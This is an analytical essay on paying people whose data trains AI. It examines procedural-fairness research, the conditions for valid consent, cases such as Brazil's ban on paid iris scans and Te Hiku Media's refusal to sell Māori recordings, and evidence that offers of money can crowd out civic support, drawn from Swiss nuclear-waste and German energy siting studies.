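Krütli and colleagues conclude that people must see a procedure as fair before they will accept its outcome, but their results do not quite support this. In the second study, an unfair procedure with a good outcome scored slightly higher (4.94) than a fair procedure with a bad one (4.75) when the rule for choosing the site was the same. Procedure ranked first in importance only in the third study, after they had dropped renewable energy and electricity imports from the outcome and split the rest into two yes-or-no features. They acknowledge that features with fewer options tend to come out as less important.

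The low weight given to the rule for choosing the site is also weak evidence about payment, because compensation appeared only as a way of attracting volunteer regions, and the description of that option said it could look like bribery. The same suspicion may explain why support for a repository fell in an earlier Swiss survey when researchers mentioned money. Participants were not chosen for living near a possible site, and Krütli and colleagues expect the outcome to matter more to people who do. The Swiss nuclear industry, which sponsored the lead author's thesis, has an interest in the finding that good procedure wins acceptance. Krütli (2015) later concluded more cautiously that good procedure is a prerequisite for acceptance but "no guarantee" of it, and ranked clear rules, transparency and useful information above having a say.

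In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) accept that people value fair procedures but argue that governments can do little to win acceptance of a policy by improving them, because whether people like the policy matters far more. Similarly, *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than people who had wanted something else.

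The two sides probably disagree partly because they measure different things. Tyler asked people how fair a procedure had seemed, and in his data people who did well also tended to think the procedure fairer. Esaiasson and colleagues focus on what an authority can change, such as whether it holds a vote, and a better procedure does not always look better to the losers. The settings also differ, since Tyler's Chicagoans had met a police officer or a judge, while most people encounter a policy only in the news. But Tyler had already argued in the 1990s, in *Governing amid Diversity*, that procedural justice also affects how legitimate people consider a national institution.

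Even if he is right, the effect on acceptance may be small. MacCoun describes a dispute over a 1987 national survey in which the political scientist James Gibson found almost no direct association between fair procedure and acceptance (0.05). Tyler and a colleague replied that procedure affects acceptance through legitimacy. The association was 0.42 between procedure and legitimacy and 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.06, about as small as the direct association Gibson found. Premises 3 and 4 of the payment argument describe a similar chain, in which seeing contributors paid leads people to judge AI fairer and therefore to accept it. Each link would have to be strong for payment to have much effect on acceptance.

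### Where fair process fails or misleads

The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that procedure loses its influence when people hold a strong moral conviction about the result. In one of her studies, people who had seen independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a guilty verdict unfair regardless of how good the trial had been. MacCoun doubts that the limit is so general, because litigants surely feel strongly about their own cases, yet losers as well as winners respond to fair hearings. Both could be right about different contributors. A photographer who thinks she should have been paid a fee resembles a litigant. But one who regards all training without permission as theft is closer to the people in Skitka's study, and a well-run consultation about fees probably won't change her mind.

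Having a say can also backfire. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues found that people who had spoken up to no effect could end up more resentful than people who had never had the chance, particularly when they learned that others also thought the result unfair. This seems to contradict the 1990 experiment, where comments that changed nothing still helped. But those students had not been promised any influence, and they had little time to discuss the result with each other. Contributors to AI constantly share their experiences, and a developer that asked for their views and then ignored them would be closer to Folger's case.

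MacCoun worries more about the cases where the effect occurs. He describes a judge who had brokered a settlement with the lawyers, then heard that the plaintiff might refuse it because she wanted a proper hearing. The judge put on his robe and staged a hearing in an otherwise empty courtroom, where she told her story from the witness stand. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest the company's decisions. A developer could use a contributors' council in the same way. Surveys might then show contributors accepting terms they would have rejected if they had known how little the council could change.

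Defenders of the research reply that researchers only describe how people react and take no position on whether people ought to be satisfied. MacCoun thinks researchers can also check whether people's beliefs about their influence match the influence they had, without deciding what a just outcome is. Hamilton suggests that a government can gain time by letting people complain about a shortage of potatoes, but perhaps not once the shortage is too severe.

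### What the theory predicts for AI

Suppose one developer sets a payment of $50 a year for each illustrator whose work it uses, and another pays $35 under terms that illustrators' elected representatives negotiated and could have changed. The theory predicts that the second developer will meet less opposition from illustrators. This prediction is extrapolated from studies of courts, workplaces and waste sites, where people usually knew who was deciding and often dealt with them in person.

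The theory doesn't predict how much smaller the negotiated payment could be. The arbitration study compared the perceived fairness of the hearing with the size of the award, but its coefficients don't convert into dollars, so nobody can use them to calculate whether $35 or $5 would be enough. The prediction also assumes that the illustrators mainly object to how the developer treated them. If AI has taken most of an illustrator's customers, the findings of Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that the loss will matter much more to her than the negotiations.

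A larger payment may also fail to resolve the complaint. MacCoun quotes a study of British patients who sued over medical injuries. They wanted honesty, recognition of the harm and assurance that doctors had learned from it, and the researchers concluded that automatic compensation would not address some of these concerns. The researchers interviewed only people who had sued, so they missed patients who would have been content with a check. Still, a levy that paid authors without disclosing which books the developer had copied would leave similar concerns unaddressed.

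The wider public would only observe how developers treat data contributors, and the nearest evidence on observers comes from layoffs. Brockner and his colleagues found that employees who kept their jobs had better morale and commitment when managers had explained the cuts and treated the departing workers with respect. So people can respond to the fair treatment of others, as premise 3 requires. But those employees knew the people who had left, and the same managers might dismiss them next. A newspaper reader has no such connection to an illustrator across the country, and may never hear how the developer set her fee.

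## Consent, and what payment does to it

A developer can pay an illustrator without asking for her consent, or ask without paying, and sometimes an offer of money makes her consent harder to trust.

Research ethics and data protection law broadly agree on four conditions for valid consent. The illustrator's consent is informed if she knows who will train on her drawings, for what purpose, and what could go wrong. It is voluntary if she can refuse without losing something she depends on. It is specific if it covers a particular use, so that permission to print a drawing in a magazine does not extend to training an image generator. It is revocable if she can withdraw it later. Brazilian law similarly requires consent to be free, informed, unambiguous and tied to a stated purpose, and it lets people withdraw consent. Miola (2025), a director of the country's data protection authority, explained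 these requirements in a vote, *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*.

Even valid consent does not give contributors a say in the model. Ajmani and colleagues describe three levels of participation in AI, rising from information to consent to agency, where people can shape what comes of their participation. An illustrator who knowingly licenses her drawings but has no influence over the model has reached the second level.

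### Four ways of asking

Under opt-in, silence counts as refusal. Opt-in comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but a badly designed version can fail every one. Most people know it as a box to tick under a long text, and *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person meets in a year would take about 76 working days. A person who refuses may also lose her account, and with it contact with friends or customers, in which case her agreement is not fully voluntary.

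An opt-out system treats everyone who doesn't object as having consented. This can work tolerably well for a low-stakes use if everybody knows about it and objecting takes a minute. Otherwise, people who have never heard of the use are counted as agreeing to it, as patients who missed the care.data leaflet would have been. For AI training, the chance to opt out often comes too late, because the developer copied the work years before offering a way to object.

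Broad consent is a single agreement to a whole class of future uses. Patients who give blood to a biobank, for example, may agree to medical research without knowing which projects will use it. Defenders say donors are consenting to a system of oversight in which an ethics committee reviews each project. A user who agrees to let a company "improve its services" usually has no such committee. The legal scholar Jane Kaye and her colleagues developed dynamic consent to deal with this weakness, replacing the single agreement with settings that donors can review and change as new uses come up.

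With collective consent, a union, a tribe or an assembly decides for its members. Communities near mines claim this kind of right. A collective body can hire a lawyer and an engineer to study the terms, and it can bargain over each use, so its consent may be better informed and more specific than an individual's. But it can also override members who object. If a photographers' guild agrees to training, an objecting member's pictures will be used too, unless the guild lets members opt out.

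### Why individual consent is hard for training data

A developer that copies pages from the web often has no reliable way to reach the people who wrote them. Some posted anonymously, some have died, and some had their work reposted by strangers. Even if the developer had contact details for a billion people, spending one minute of staff time on each would take about 8,000 people working full-time for a year. Most of the people contacted would probably never reply, so if the developer needed each person to opt in, it would have to leave out nearly everything.

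Developers treat the difficulty of asking contributors as a reason to do without individual consent. It could equally be a reason to train on less data, or to negotiate with bodies that represent contributors. The right conclusion depends on how much weight consent deserves against the benefits of the model.

Much data also concerns more than one person. A memoirist who licenses her book also licenses what she wrote about her former husband. A message thread has at least two authors, and a DNA sample reveals something about the donor's relatives. If one person's agreement is enough, the others have no control, but if everyone must agree, any one of them can block the license. It is also unclear who should be paid, for example whether the former husband should get part of the memoirist's fee.

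Revocability is the hardest condition for AI training to meet. If the memoirist withdraws, the developer can delete her book from its dataset, but the finished model's parameters still reflect it. Retraining the model without the book would remove its influence, but this is too expensive to do for each person who withdraws. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, but it is hard to check that the data's influence is gone. A developer can therefore honestly promise little more than to leave the book out of its next model.

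### Consent with and without payment

Consent and payment occur in all four combinations.

| | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributors agreed** | HarperCollins' licensing of books to Microsoft | Speech that volunteers donate to Mozilla's Common Voice |
| **Contributors did not validly agree** | Face scans that contractors collected for Google in 2019 | Scraped datasets such as Books3 and LAION |

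HarperCollins asked its authors before including their books. Contributors to Common Voice, a project of the nonprofit Mozilla, also chose to take part, although they are unpaid and consent to almost any use. They read sentences aloud, and Mozilla publishes the recordings for anyone to use, including companies.

Google wanted its Pixel 4 phone to recognize a wide range of faces, including those of people with dark skin, whom earlier systems had often recognized badly. In October 2019 the New York *Daily News* reported that contractors working for a staffing agency had collected face scans for Google in exchange for $5 gift cards. Several contractors said supervisors had sent them to find homeless people in Atlanta and had told them to hurry people through the process and hide that the phone was recording. Google suspended the work. The people scanned had agreed and been paid, but on the contractors'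 account they didn't know what they were agreeing to, and Google's good reason for wanting varied faces didn't make up for that.

### Brazil's ban on paying for iris scans

Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, runs a project called World. It photographs people's irises and issues each person a World ID, digital proof that the holder is a real and unique person. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reports that the scans also train software to tell irises apart, so the people scanned are data contributors as well as users. State prosecutors say more than 400,000 people had their eyes scanned in the city of São Paulo, for rewards of 300 to 700 reais (roughly $55 to $130), as reported in Gonçalves (2026), *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*.

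In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority ordered the company to stop paying for iris scans, in cryptocurrency or any other form, and in February the authority's board rejected the company's appeal. The authority reasoned that payment "may interfere with the free expression of the will of individuals" (quoted in English in Sherman, 2025, *Paying for Iris Scans*).

A later vote by another director, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (Sabbat, 2025), sets out the reasoning more fully. It quotes his colleague Miriam Wimmer, who found that money was often the main or only reason people agreed, and that they gave little or no attention to the risks or the purpose. She argued that the poorer the person, the more the offer compromises the decision. She also found that many people seemed unaware that the company was using their scans to create a global digital identity. In her view, this strengthened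 the case that they had agreed only for the money.

Research ethicists call this worry undue inducement, meaning an offer so attractive that it leads people to accept a risk against their better judgment. It differs from coercion, which involves a threat, and from exploitation, which involves giving someone an unfairly small share. If paying $55 exploits people, the company should pay more, but if $55 is an undue inducement, paying more makes the problem worse.

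Tools for Humanity tried several times to keep some form of payment. In March 2025 it proposed that its staff stop discussing the reward and that users claim it through a separate app. It also wanted to replace consent with another legal ground, fraud prevention. Miola rejected both ideas. He wrote that the order required the company to end the payment, not just separate it from the scan, and that changing the legal ground would undermine the right to withdraw that people had when they agreed.

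In May the company offered to pay users only when friends they had invited got scanned. The authority's inspectors thought this complied with the order, but Sabbat disagreed, because the money would still depend entirely on collecting more irises. Wimmer and the authority's president voted with him.

The authority barred the company from paying for iris scans but left it free to scan irises without payment, so these decisions are narrower than the headlines about a ban suggest. They were precautionary, and Miola stressed that the authority had not yet decided whether the consent already collected was valid.

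The result looks odd because a poor Brazilian is allowed to give away something she isn't allowed to sell. The best defense of it is that agreeing without payment is better evidence that she wants a World ID. The company had stopped operating in Brazil by the time it proposed the referral scheme, which suggests it didn't expect many people to sign up without payment.

Still, if poverty alone invalidated consent, it would also invalidate the employment contracts of poor people who take night shifts because they need the money, which few people would accept. There is also some evidence that payment doesn't blind people to risk. In 2004 the physician Scott Halpern and his colleagues asked 126 American patients with high blood pressure about hypothetical drug trials. Higher pay made the patients more willing to join, but they remained just as sensitive to the risks. However, those patients were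 given a description of the risks, while many people in São Paulo apparently didn't know what the scan was for. The lack of information therefore seems the stronger half of the authority's case. The comparison with night shifts is also imperfect, because people can never replace their irises.

This reasoning does little to justify a ban on paying novelists. A novelist usually knows what she is selling, can get advice from an agent, and can wait for a better offer. The danger is greatest when companies buy faces, voices and medical records from people who badly need the money, to whom a modest payment is most likely to look generous.

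In July 2026 São Paulo's prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and a Brazilian subsidiary of Amazon, whose servers they say may have stored the iris data. They want at least 240 million reais in collective damages, deletion of the scans, and a permanent ban on paying for irises. Correio do Brasil's *Empresas viram alvo de ação do MP por escaneamento de íris* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claims that scanning sites were concentrated in poorer outlying areas and near metro stations, and that Tools for Humanity kept giving benefits inside its app after the authority's order. Tools for Humanity replied that it keeps no database of Brazilians' biometric data, because it splits the data into fragments and doesn't retain them after verification.

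By the prosecutors' figures, the company had already paid people between 120 million and 280 million reais. The payments didn't protect it from regulators or prosecutors, who act for the public. They may have satisfied many of the people who received them, since the lawsuit doesn't show what most of those people think.

### Te Hiku Media's refusal to sell

Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, gathered recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language, and used them to build software that transcribes speech. Technology companies then tried to buy the rights to the data. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that Te Hiku turned them down. Peter-Lucas Jones, now its chief executive, said that Māori grandparents had had the language beaten out of them, and "now they want to sell our language back to us as a service".

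Te Hiku shares its data and tools only under a Kaitiakitanga license, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Mahelona (2022), one of Te Hiku's leading technologists, lists the conditions in the presentation *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*. The work must build Māori capability, and whoever does it must be accountable to the community the data came from and return benefits to it. According to the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the license covers all partnerships with outside bodies.

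This is collective consent, and it does well on several of the four conditions. Te Hiku has its own engineers, so it understands what a partner wants to do, and it can decide about each partner separately. It also builds models itself, so it keeps control of both the recordings and the trained models. That partly solves the problem that data can't be removed from a trained model, since the people who might want to withdraw a model are the ones running it.

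Te Hiku refused to let someone else own the recordings and sell products made from them, but it did not object to money itself. New Zealand's government funds its Papa Reo project, which helps smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools while keeping control of their data, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. A higher offer would not have answered Te Hiku's objection, although a partnership on its own terms might have.

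The case is weaker evidence about Māori speakers in general, because Te Hiku's leaders made the decision and some speakers might have preferred to sell their own recordings. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori scholar of data and technology, argues on the blog Taiuru that Māori themselves often commercialize the language, for example by charging for an online dictionary, and that nobody objects until a Māori-owned business is under threat.

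Refusal also has limited reach, because Te Hiku can withhold its own archive but not every recording of Māori on the internet. Jones told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that it was "concerning" to see a non-Māori organization release a speech model.

### Do people care about being asked?

Te Hiku had a particular history with the people making the offers, but polls suggest that the wish to be asked is much more widespread. In November 2026 YouGov surveyed just over 1,000 adults in each of France, Germany, Italy, Ireland, Spain and Poland. Between 73% and 87%, depending on the country, opposed technology companies using personal data to train AI without asking first, even if people could opt out later (Palstra, 2026, *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*). Between 52% and 72% did not trust companies such as Meta and OpenAI to protect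 their data when developing AI.

People vs Big Tech, the campaign group that commissioned the survey, was fighting an EU proposal to allow this kind of use without explicit consent, so it had an interest in finding high opposition. A question that mentioned better medical tools or cheaper services would probably have found less opposition, though it would have had to change many people's answers to produce a majority in favor. The poll measured attitudes to permission and doesn't show whether payment would have changed anyone's answer.

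Most AI practitioners oppose training on copyrighted work without explicit consent, though by a smaller majority than the public. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 212 members of the public with 76 AI researchers and developers. Among the public, 90% were opposed and 4% in favor, compared with 64% and 31% among the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners see licensing as slow and expensive, and may also gain personally from faster progress.

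Respondents were recruited in 2025, partly through university email lists and Reddit, so the exact percentages don't describe any national population. More than half of the public respondents also used chatbots, so many people evidently use systems whose training they object to.

The experiment in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* seems to point the other way. In early 2026, 205 people in Switzerland tried a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming referendums. Researchers then asked each person to donate the anonymized conversation to train an open-source model. Some people got a simple yes-or-no question. Others also got a label explaining the model's data and safeguards, a dashboard, or both. The dashboard let them choose how much of the conversation to share, for what purposes, where to store it and for how long.

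In every group, 90% to 93% agreed to donate. People with the dashboard felt more in control but were not significantly more likely to donate. The researchers conclude from a further statistical test that the controls had no effect on donation, but that conclusion is too strong. With 90% donating after the plain question, there was little room for an increase, and the estimate for the dashboard is compatible with anything from halving the odds of donating to quadrupling them.

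The experiment didn't test whether people care about being asked, because the researchers asked everyone. It compared simple consent with more elaborate consent and found that simple consent was enough for people to agree. The setting also encouraged generosity. The project was noncommercial, it used a model from two Swiss public universities, and about half of the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts. The donation was simulated, although participants learned this only afterwards. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to Meta.

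The participants were happy to donate their conversations, but most limited how they could be used. Of the 102 people who had the dashboard, 68% allowed academic research only, and 60% wanted the data deleted once the research was done. A company that wanted the same conversations for a commercial model would have had permission from at most a third of them.

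## When payment raises support and when it lowers it

The Swiss participants gave researchers their chatbot conversations for free. Some people might have refused if the researchers had offered 20 francs for each conversation. Economists use the term "crowding out" for cases where an offer of money weakens people's civic or moral motive for doing something. Premise 2 of the payment argument assumes that contributors will see money as a remedy, but crowding out is one way payment could make matters worse.

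### One sum, four meanings

Suppose an AI developer sends an illustrator $500. The money is a price if it comes with a license form that she can sign or throw away. It is damages if the developer admits to copying her drawings and lists which ones. It is a shared benefit if every illustrator in the country gets the same amount after a profitable year. If it arrives the week before she testifies to a parliamentary committee about AI, she will probably take it for a bribe, meant to make her set aside her own judgment or her duty to others.

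How much money is enough depends on how a contributor sees the payment. She can compare a price with other offers, damages with her losses, and a share of the benefits with the developer's profits. If she thinks the money is a bribe, doubling it will probably make her more suspicious.

The payer doesn't fully control how people interpret a payment. The World Economic Forum's *Can you pay people to do the right thing?* describes a study of day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, six of which began fining parents who picked up their children late. More parents then came late, as Neuteleers (2017) also recounts. The usual explanation is that the centers meant the fine as a penalty, but parents treated it as the price of extra child care.

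The payer can still influence how people interpret the payment. According to Clean Energy Wire's *The wind farm saves our swimming pool*, the mayor of Hünfelden, a German municipality, said the financial incentive had helped because the town could argue that the wind farm would save its pool. The same revenue would have been much harder to defend as a fee for spoiling the view.

### The Swiss repository surveys

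In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village in central Switzerland. Nagra, which is responsible for disposing of the country's nuclear waste, wanted to bury low- and medium-level waste nearby. The economists published the results in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*.

Interviewers asked residents to suppose that Nagra had proposed their community, federal experts had examined the proposal, and parliament had decided to build there. When asked whether they would accept this at a town meeting, 50.8% said yes. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum funded by all Swiss taxpayers. Support fell to 24.6%.

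Residents were offered a large sum, either $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 per person per year, and those who refused were offered more, up to $8,700. Only one person who refused the first offer accepted the second. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the amount made no difference, and that in another survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

Two other explanations fit these results less well. Residents might have refused in the hope of a better offer, but then more should have accepted when one came. They might also have taken such a large payment as a sign of hidden danger, but only about 6% said they saw a link between its size and the risk.

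But the same people answered both questions within minutes, so someone who had just agreed out of duty may have taken the offer as a hint that her agreement wasn't enough. In a real dispute, people usually hear about the money while they are still making up their minds. The money was also hypothetical, so people could refuse it on principle without giving anything up. The surveys are good evidence that an offer can lower support, but weak evidence of how much an actual payment would.

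### The model

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the fall with a small model, in which a resident chooses a level of support S to maximize

p(S)[B − C + E] + D(E, S) − K(S)

The symbols stand for the following:

- S is how much she does for the project, such as turning out to vote for it or persuading neighbors.
- p(S) is the probability that the repository gets built, which rises with S, though by less and less.
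- B is her benefit from the repository, such as local jobs, and C is her cost, such as health risks or a fall in the value of her house.
- E is the external payment, which she receives only if the repository gets built.
- D(E, S) is the satisfaction she gets from doing her civic duty. It grows with her support, and it may shrink when someone pays her.
- K(S) is the cost of the support itself, in time and effort.

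She keeps adding support until a little more of it is no longer worth the effort. In symbols, that is where p′(S)[B − C + E] + ∂D/∂S − K′(S) = 0, with p′ and K′ as the slopes of p and K. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, work out how this point moves when the payment rises. The direction depends on the sign of

p′(S) + ∂²D/∂E∂S

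Here p′(S) is the ordinary incentive, because more money makes it more worthwhile to help the project succeed. The other term is how much a higher payment changes the civic satisfaction she gets from a little more support. If money reduces that satisfaction, the term is negative, and if it outweighs p′(S), a higher payment lowers support.

Suppose an hour of campaigning raises the repository's chance of approval by one in a thousand. A payment of $4,000 then makes that hour worth only $4 more to a resident, so she will campaign less if being paid takes away more than $4 worth of pride. One resident seldom has much influence over a public decision, so the financial incentive to campaign is weak, and a modest loss of civic motivation can outweigh it. By contrast, a novelist deciding whether to license her own book gets the full $4,000 if she signs. If the model is right, money could persuade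 many contributors to sign licenses while making them, or their neighbors, less willing to defend AI in public.

Suppose a village of 1,000 people votes on the repository. Each resident regards it as a burden of 10 points and votes yes if civic motive and payment together exceed 10. Civic motive is worth 20 points to 250 residents, 12 points to another 250, and 4 points to the remaining 500. Without a payment, the first two groups, 500 residents in all, vote yes.

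| Payment | Yes votes if civic motive survives | Yes votes if the payment halves civic motive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 500 | 250 |
| 7 points | 1,000 | 500 |
| 9 points | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the payment halves civic motive, an offer of 3 points loses the support of moderately public-spirited residents, whose remaining 6 points of motive plus 3 of money fall short of the 10 needed, and wins over none of the people who opposed the repository. An offer of 7 points only restores the village's original level of support. A payer who can't afford to be generous may do better to offer nothing.

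In this example, a large enough payment always raises support. But higher offers hardly changed support among Wolfenschiessen's residents. Either even $8,700 a year was too little, or larger offers did more damage to civic motive.

### The compensation cycle

In *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard*, a 1996 companion paper, Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger reported that 83% of the people who turned down the money said they could not be bribed. The paper called this the bribe effect. But in 1994 a majority of the village's voters approved the repository together with a compensation package.

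The economists used the term "compensation cycle" for this sequence, in which people reject an offer and later accept one. Their paper's title alludes to Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Visit*, in which a rich old woman promises a poor town a fortune if somebody kills the man who once wronged her. The townspeople refuse indignantly, but they start buying things on credit and eventually kill him, having persuaded themselves that justice requires it.

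The play suggests a cynical reading, in which people hold out only until they find a respectable excuse. A kinder reading is that residents had time between the survey and the vote to discuss whether the repository was safe and whether somebody had to take the waste. On this reading, once they had their own reasons to say yes, the money no longer had to be the reason, and they could accept it as a fair return for a burden. One village's change of mind can't show which reading is right.

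The village's approval wasn't enough, because the canton (the Swiss equivalent of a state) also had a vote. According to Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland*, a majority in the region rejected the repository in two referendums.

### Taboo trade-offs

In Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's model, money can damage a civic motive, but the model doesn't explain why money damages some motives and not others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs helps explain this. A taboo trade-off sets something people hold sacred, such as a child's life, against something ordinary, such as money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred things against each other.

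In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on either a boy's liver transplant or the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned an administrator who chose the other needs. They also thought worse of one who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once, as if even weighing the options were shameful. When the choice was between two sick boys, long thought made the administrator look better.

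This fits Wolfenschiessen. Without a payment, residents were weighing the country's need for a safe repository against the safety of their own valley, and a decent person could choose either. The payment added a financial reason to accept. *Negotiating With NIMBY* ("not in my backyard"; The Dish, 2013) quotes Michael O'Hare, a public policy professor who has studied siting disputes for decades, as saying that to residents an offer can sound like "How much do we have to pay you to give your children cancer?"

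Most payments for data probably don't break a taboo. Stock photographers already sell their pictures, and a developer is one more buyer. Payment is more likely to offend when people don't see the material as something to sell, as with recordings of a dead parent's voice or the Māori recordings that Te Hiku refused to sell.

The taboo also depends on how people describe the trade. Societies trade money against lives whenever they set a budget for road safety, and few people are outraged, because nobody has to state the price of a life. Tetlock found that people object less to a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. A developer could use such framing to explain honestly what a payment is for, or to disguise a purchase that contributors would reject if they understood it.

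### Evidence from power lines and wind farms

Later research doesn't always show crowding out. Neuteleers cites a 2015 review of crowding out in environmental policy that found the evidence inconclusive, partly because researchers used inconsistent terms and methods.

Simora and colleagues ran one of the larger tests, asking 6,568 Germans how they would vote in an imaginary referendum on new overhead power lines in their neighborhood. They randomly divided respondents into three groups. One group heard nothing about money. A second heard that the community would receive €100, €250 or €500 per household each year to spend on nature conservation. The third heard that each household would receive one of those sums directly. Unlike the people in Wolfenschiessen, each respondent answered only one version of the question.

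| Offer | Yes votes |
|---|---|
| No payment | 66.8% |
| To the community, all amounts | 65.5% |
| To each household, €100 | 62.0% |
| To each household, €250 | 61.4% |
| To each household, €500 | 64.4% |

Household payments of €100 and €250 lowered support by about five percentage points, a fifth of the drop in Wolfenschiessen. The €500 payment made no significant difference. Neither did community payments, which Simora and colleagues had expected to raise support because they would leave civic motives intact.

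No payment had a significant effect once city residents, who are unlikely to get a power line next door, were left out. Crowding out is therefore least certain among the people a real offer would reach, though the smaller sample also makes an effect harder to detect. The result gives more reason to doubt that payments help than to expect them to do harm.

Studies of wind farms are more encouraging. In *Can't buy me acceptance?*, Knauf (2022) asked 811 Germans to choose between hypothetical wind projects near their homes that offered different mixes of discounted electricity, payments to the municipality and payments for social purposes. The benefits raised acceptance most among supporters of wind power. They also raised it among the large group with weak preferences, but had little effect on the small group of opponents.

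Knauf also found that the benefits did not ensure that people thought the distribution was fair, even among those with weak preferences. This is a problem for the argument that payment wins acceptance for AI by making it seem fairer. Knauf's respondents could accept a wind farm because they liked cheap electricity, without thinking it any fairer. A benefit of that kind influences only the people who receive it, not the wider public.

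In *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion about paying communities to accept nuclear waste than Frey and Oberholzer-Gee did. In their randomized choice experiment, the prospect of a nearby repository made people less favorable to nuclear power itself. They interpret this as free riding, since people wanted the electricity but not the waste. Economic incentives reduced the free riding and could "potentially" help solve the siting problem. As in the other experiments, the choices were hypothetical.

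The Swiss public also seems comfortable with some payment. In a 2023 survey that Nagra commissioned, 71% of respondents agreed that the region hosting a repository should get a reward, as long as it isn't excessive (gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024)). Among residents of Nördlich Lägern, the region Nagra has chosen, 64% agreed. Nagra has an interest in these results, and the wording made it easy to agree, since few people would support an excessive reward or oppose a modest one.

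The survey doesn't contradict the findings from Wolfenschiessen, because the questions differ. Someone can think a host region deserves a reward and still vote no when the request to host comes with an offer of cash. The newer question also described the money as a reward for a region, and 60% of respondents said the region deserved the whole country's solidarity, which is close to the idea of a shared benefit. Even so, 77% expected tensions among people in the region.

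### What the effect depends on

These results suggest that timing matters a lot, because an offer made before people have decided whether a project is acceptable can look like an attempt to decide for them. In Nördlich Lägern, pollsters asked about a reward after Nagra had announced that it chose the site on geological grounds. AI developers have the opposite problem, since they mostly make offers after copying people's data. Many contributors therefore can't treat the money as a price and have to see it as damages or a shared benefit.

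If a payment lowers support, withdrawing it may not undo the harm. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst, 2004) shows in a theoretical model that a payment can reduce the number of people who contribute to a common good, and that removing it doesn't restore the norm and may reduce contributions further. The Haifa parents similarly kept arriving late after the centers dropped the fine. A platform that starts paying its volunteers for posts and then stops might therefore end up with fewer posts than if it had never paid.

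It also matters who makes the offer and how much people trust them. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about the planned repository at Yucca Mountain. Their willingness to accept it depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the site safely. An offer from a company that wants a permit, such as a data center developer's promises to a town, can look like an attempt to buy votes. A payment the law requires of every company is harder to see as a bribe, because no company chose to make it.

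In 2019, the German state of Brandenburg adopted a rule requiring the operator of each new wind turbine to pay €10,000 a year to municipalities within three kilometers. Mey (2024), in *Regional value added through financial participation in the energy transition*, reports that the municipalities began receiving money only in 2024, so nobody yet knows whether the levy has changed local opinion. She calls financial participation "not a panacea" because residents also want timely information and a part in the decisions.

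Paying a community as a whole avoids some of the awkwardness of paying individuals. García, Cherry and colleagues (2016), in *Willingness to accept local wind energy development*, asked households to choose between versions of a wind park that varied in the number of turbines, the private payment and the public payment. Households preferred public compensation and would accept a smaller amount if it was public. But a public payment can miss the people the project harms. In Simora and colleagues' German power-line study, 21% of the no voters who were told about a community payment said it wouldn't benefit them personally.

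Councils may also value the money for reasons their residents don't share. The University of Oslo describes Norwegian municipalities that saw welfare services and a stable local economy as their main tasks, and nature protection as much less central. Wind revenue was useful to them even though it did nothing for the landscape. A residents' group that cared mostly about the landscape could reasonably say the council had sold something it didn't value.

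In Mühlenfließ, Brandenburg, landowners lease ground for 22 turbines, and everyone who owns land in the suitable area gets a share of the rent, including those with no turbine on their own plot. Mey reports that the owners agreed on this among themselves. The closest equivalent for data would be a fund that pays every member of a group of illustrators, whether or not anyone can show that a model used that member's drawings.

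An offer can also make people more afraid. In the power-line study, 37% of no voters said they took the compensation as a bad sign. But the share was about as high among people told about community payments, and support hardly fell in that group, so alarm alone doesn't explain why household payments did worse. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) cite a survey of economic experiments by Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes, in which only about a third of the experiments fit the idea that a payment reveals bad news. Most of the evidence seemed to reflect how the payment framed the situation. But those experiments often involved harmless tasks, and people have much better reason to wonder what the money is for when the offer involves a nuclear repository or an iris scan. If the risk is real, a fall in support after an offer may mean that people understand the deal better, and a payer shouldn't try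 to prevent that.

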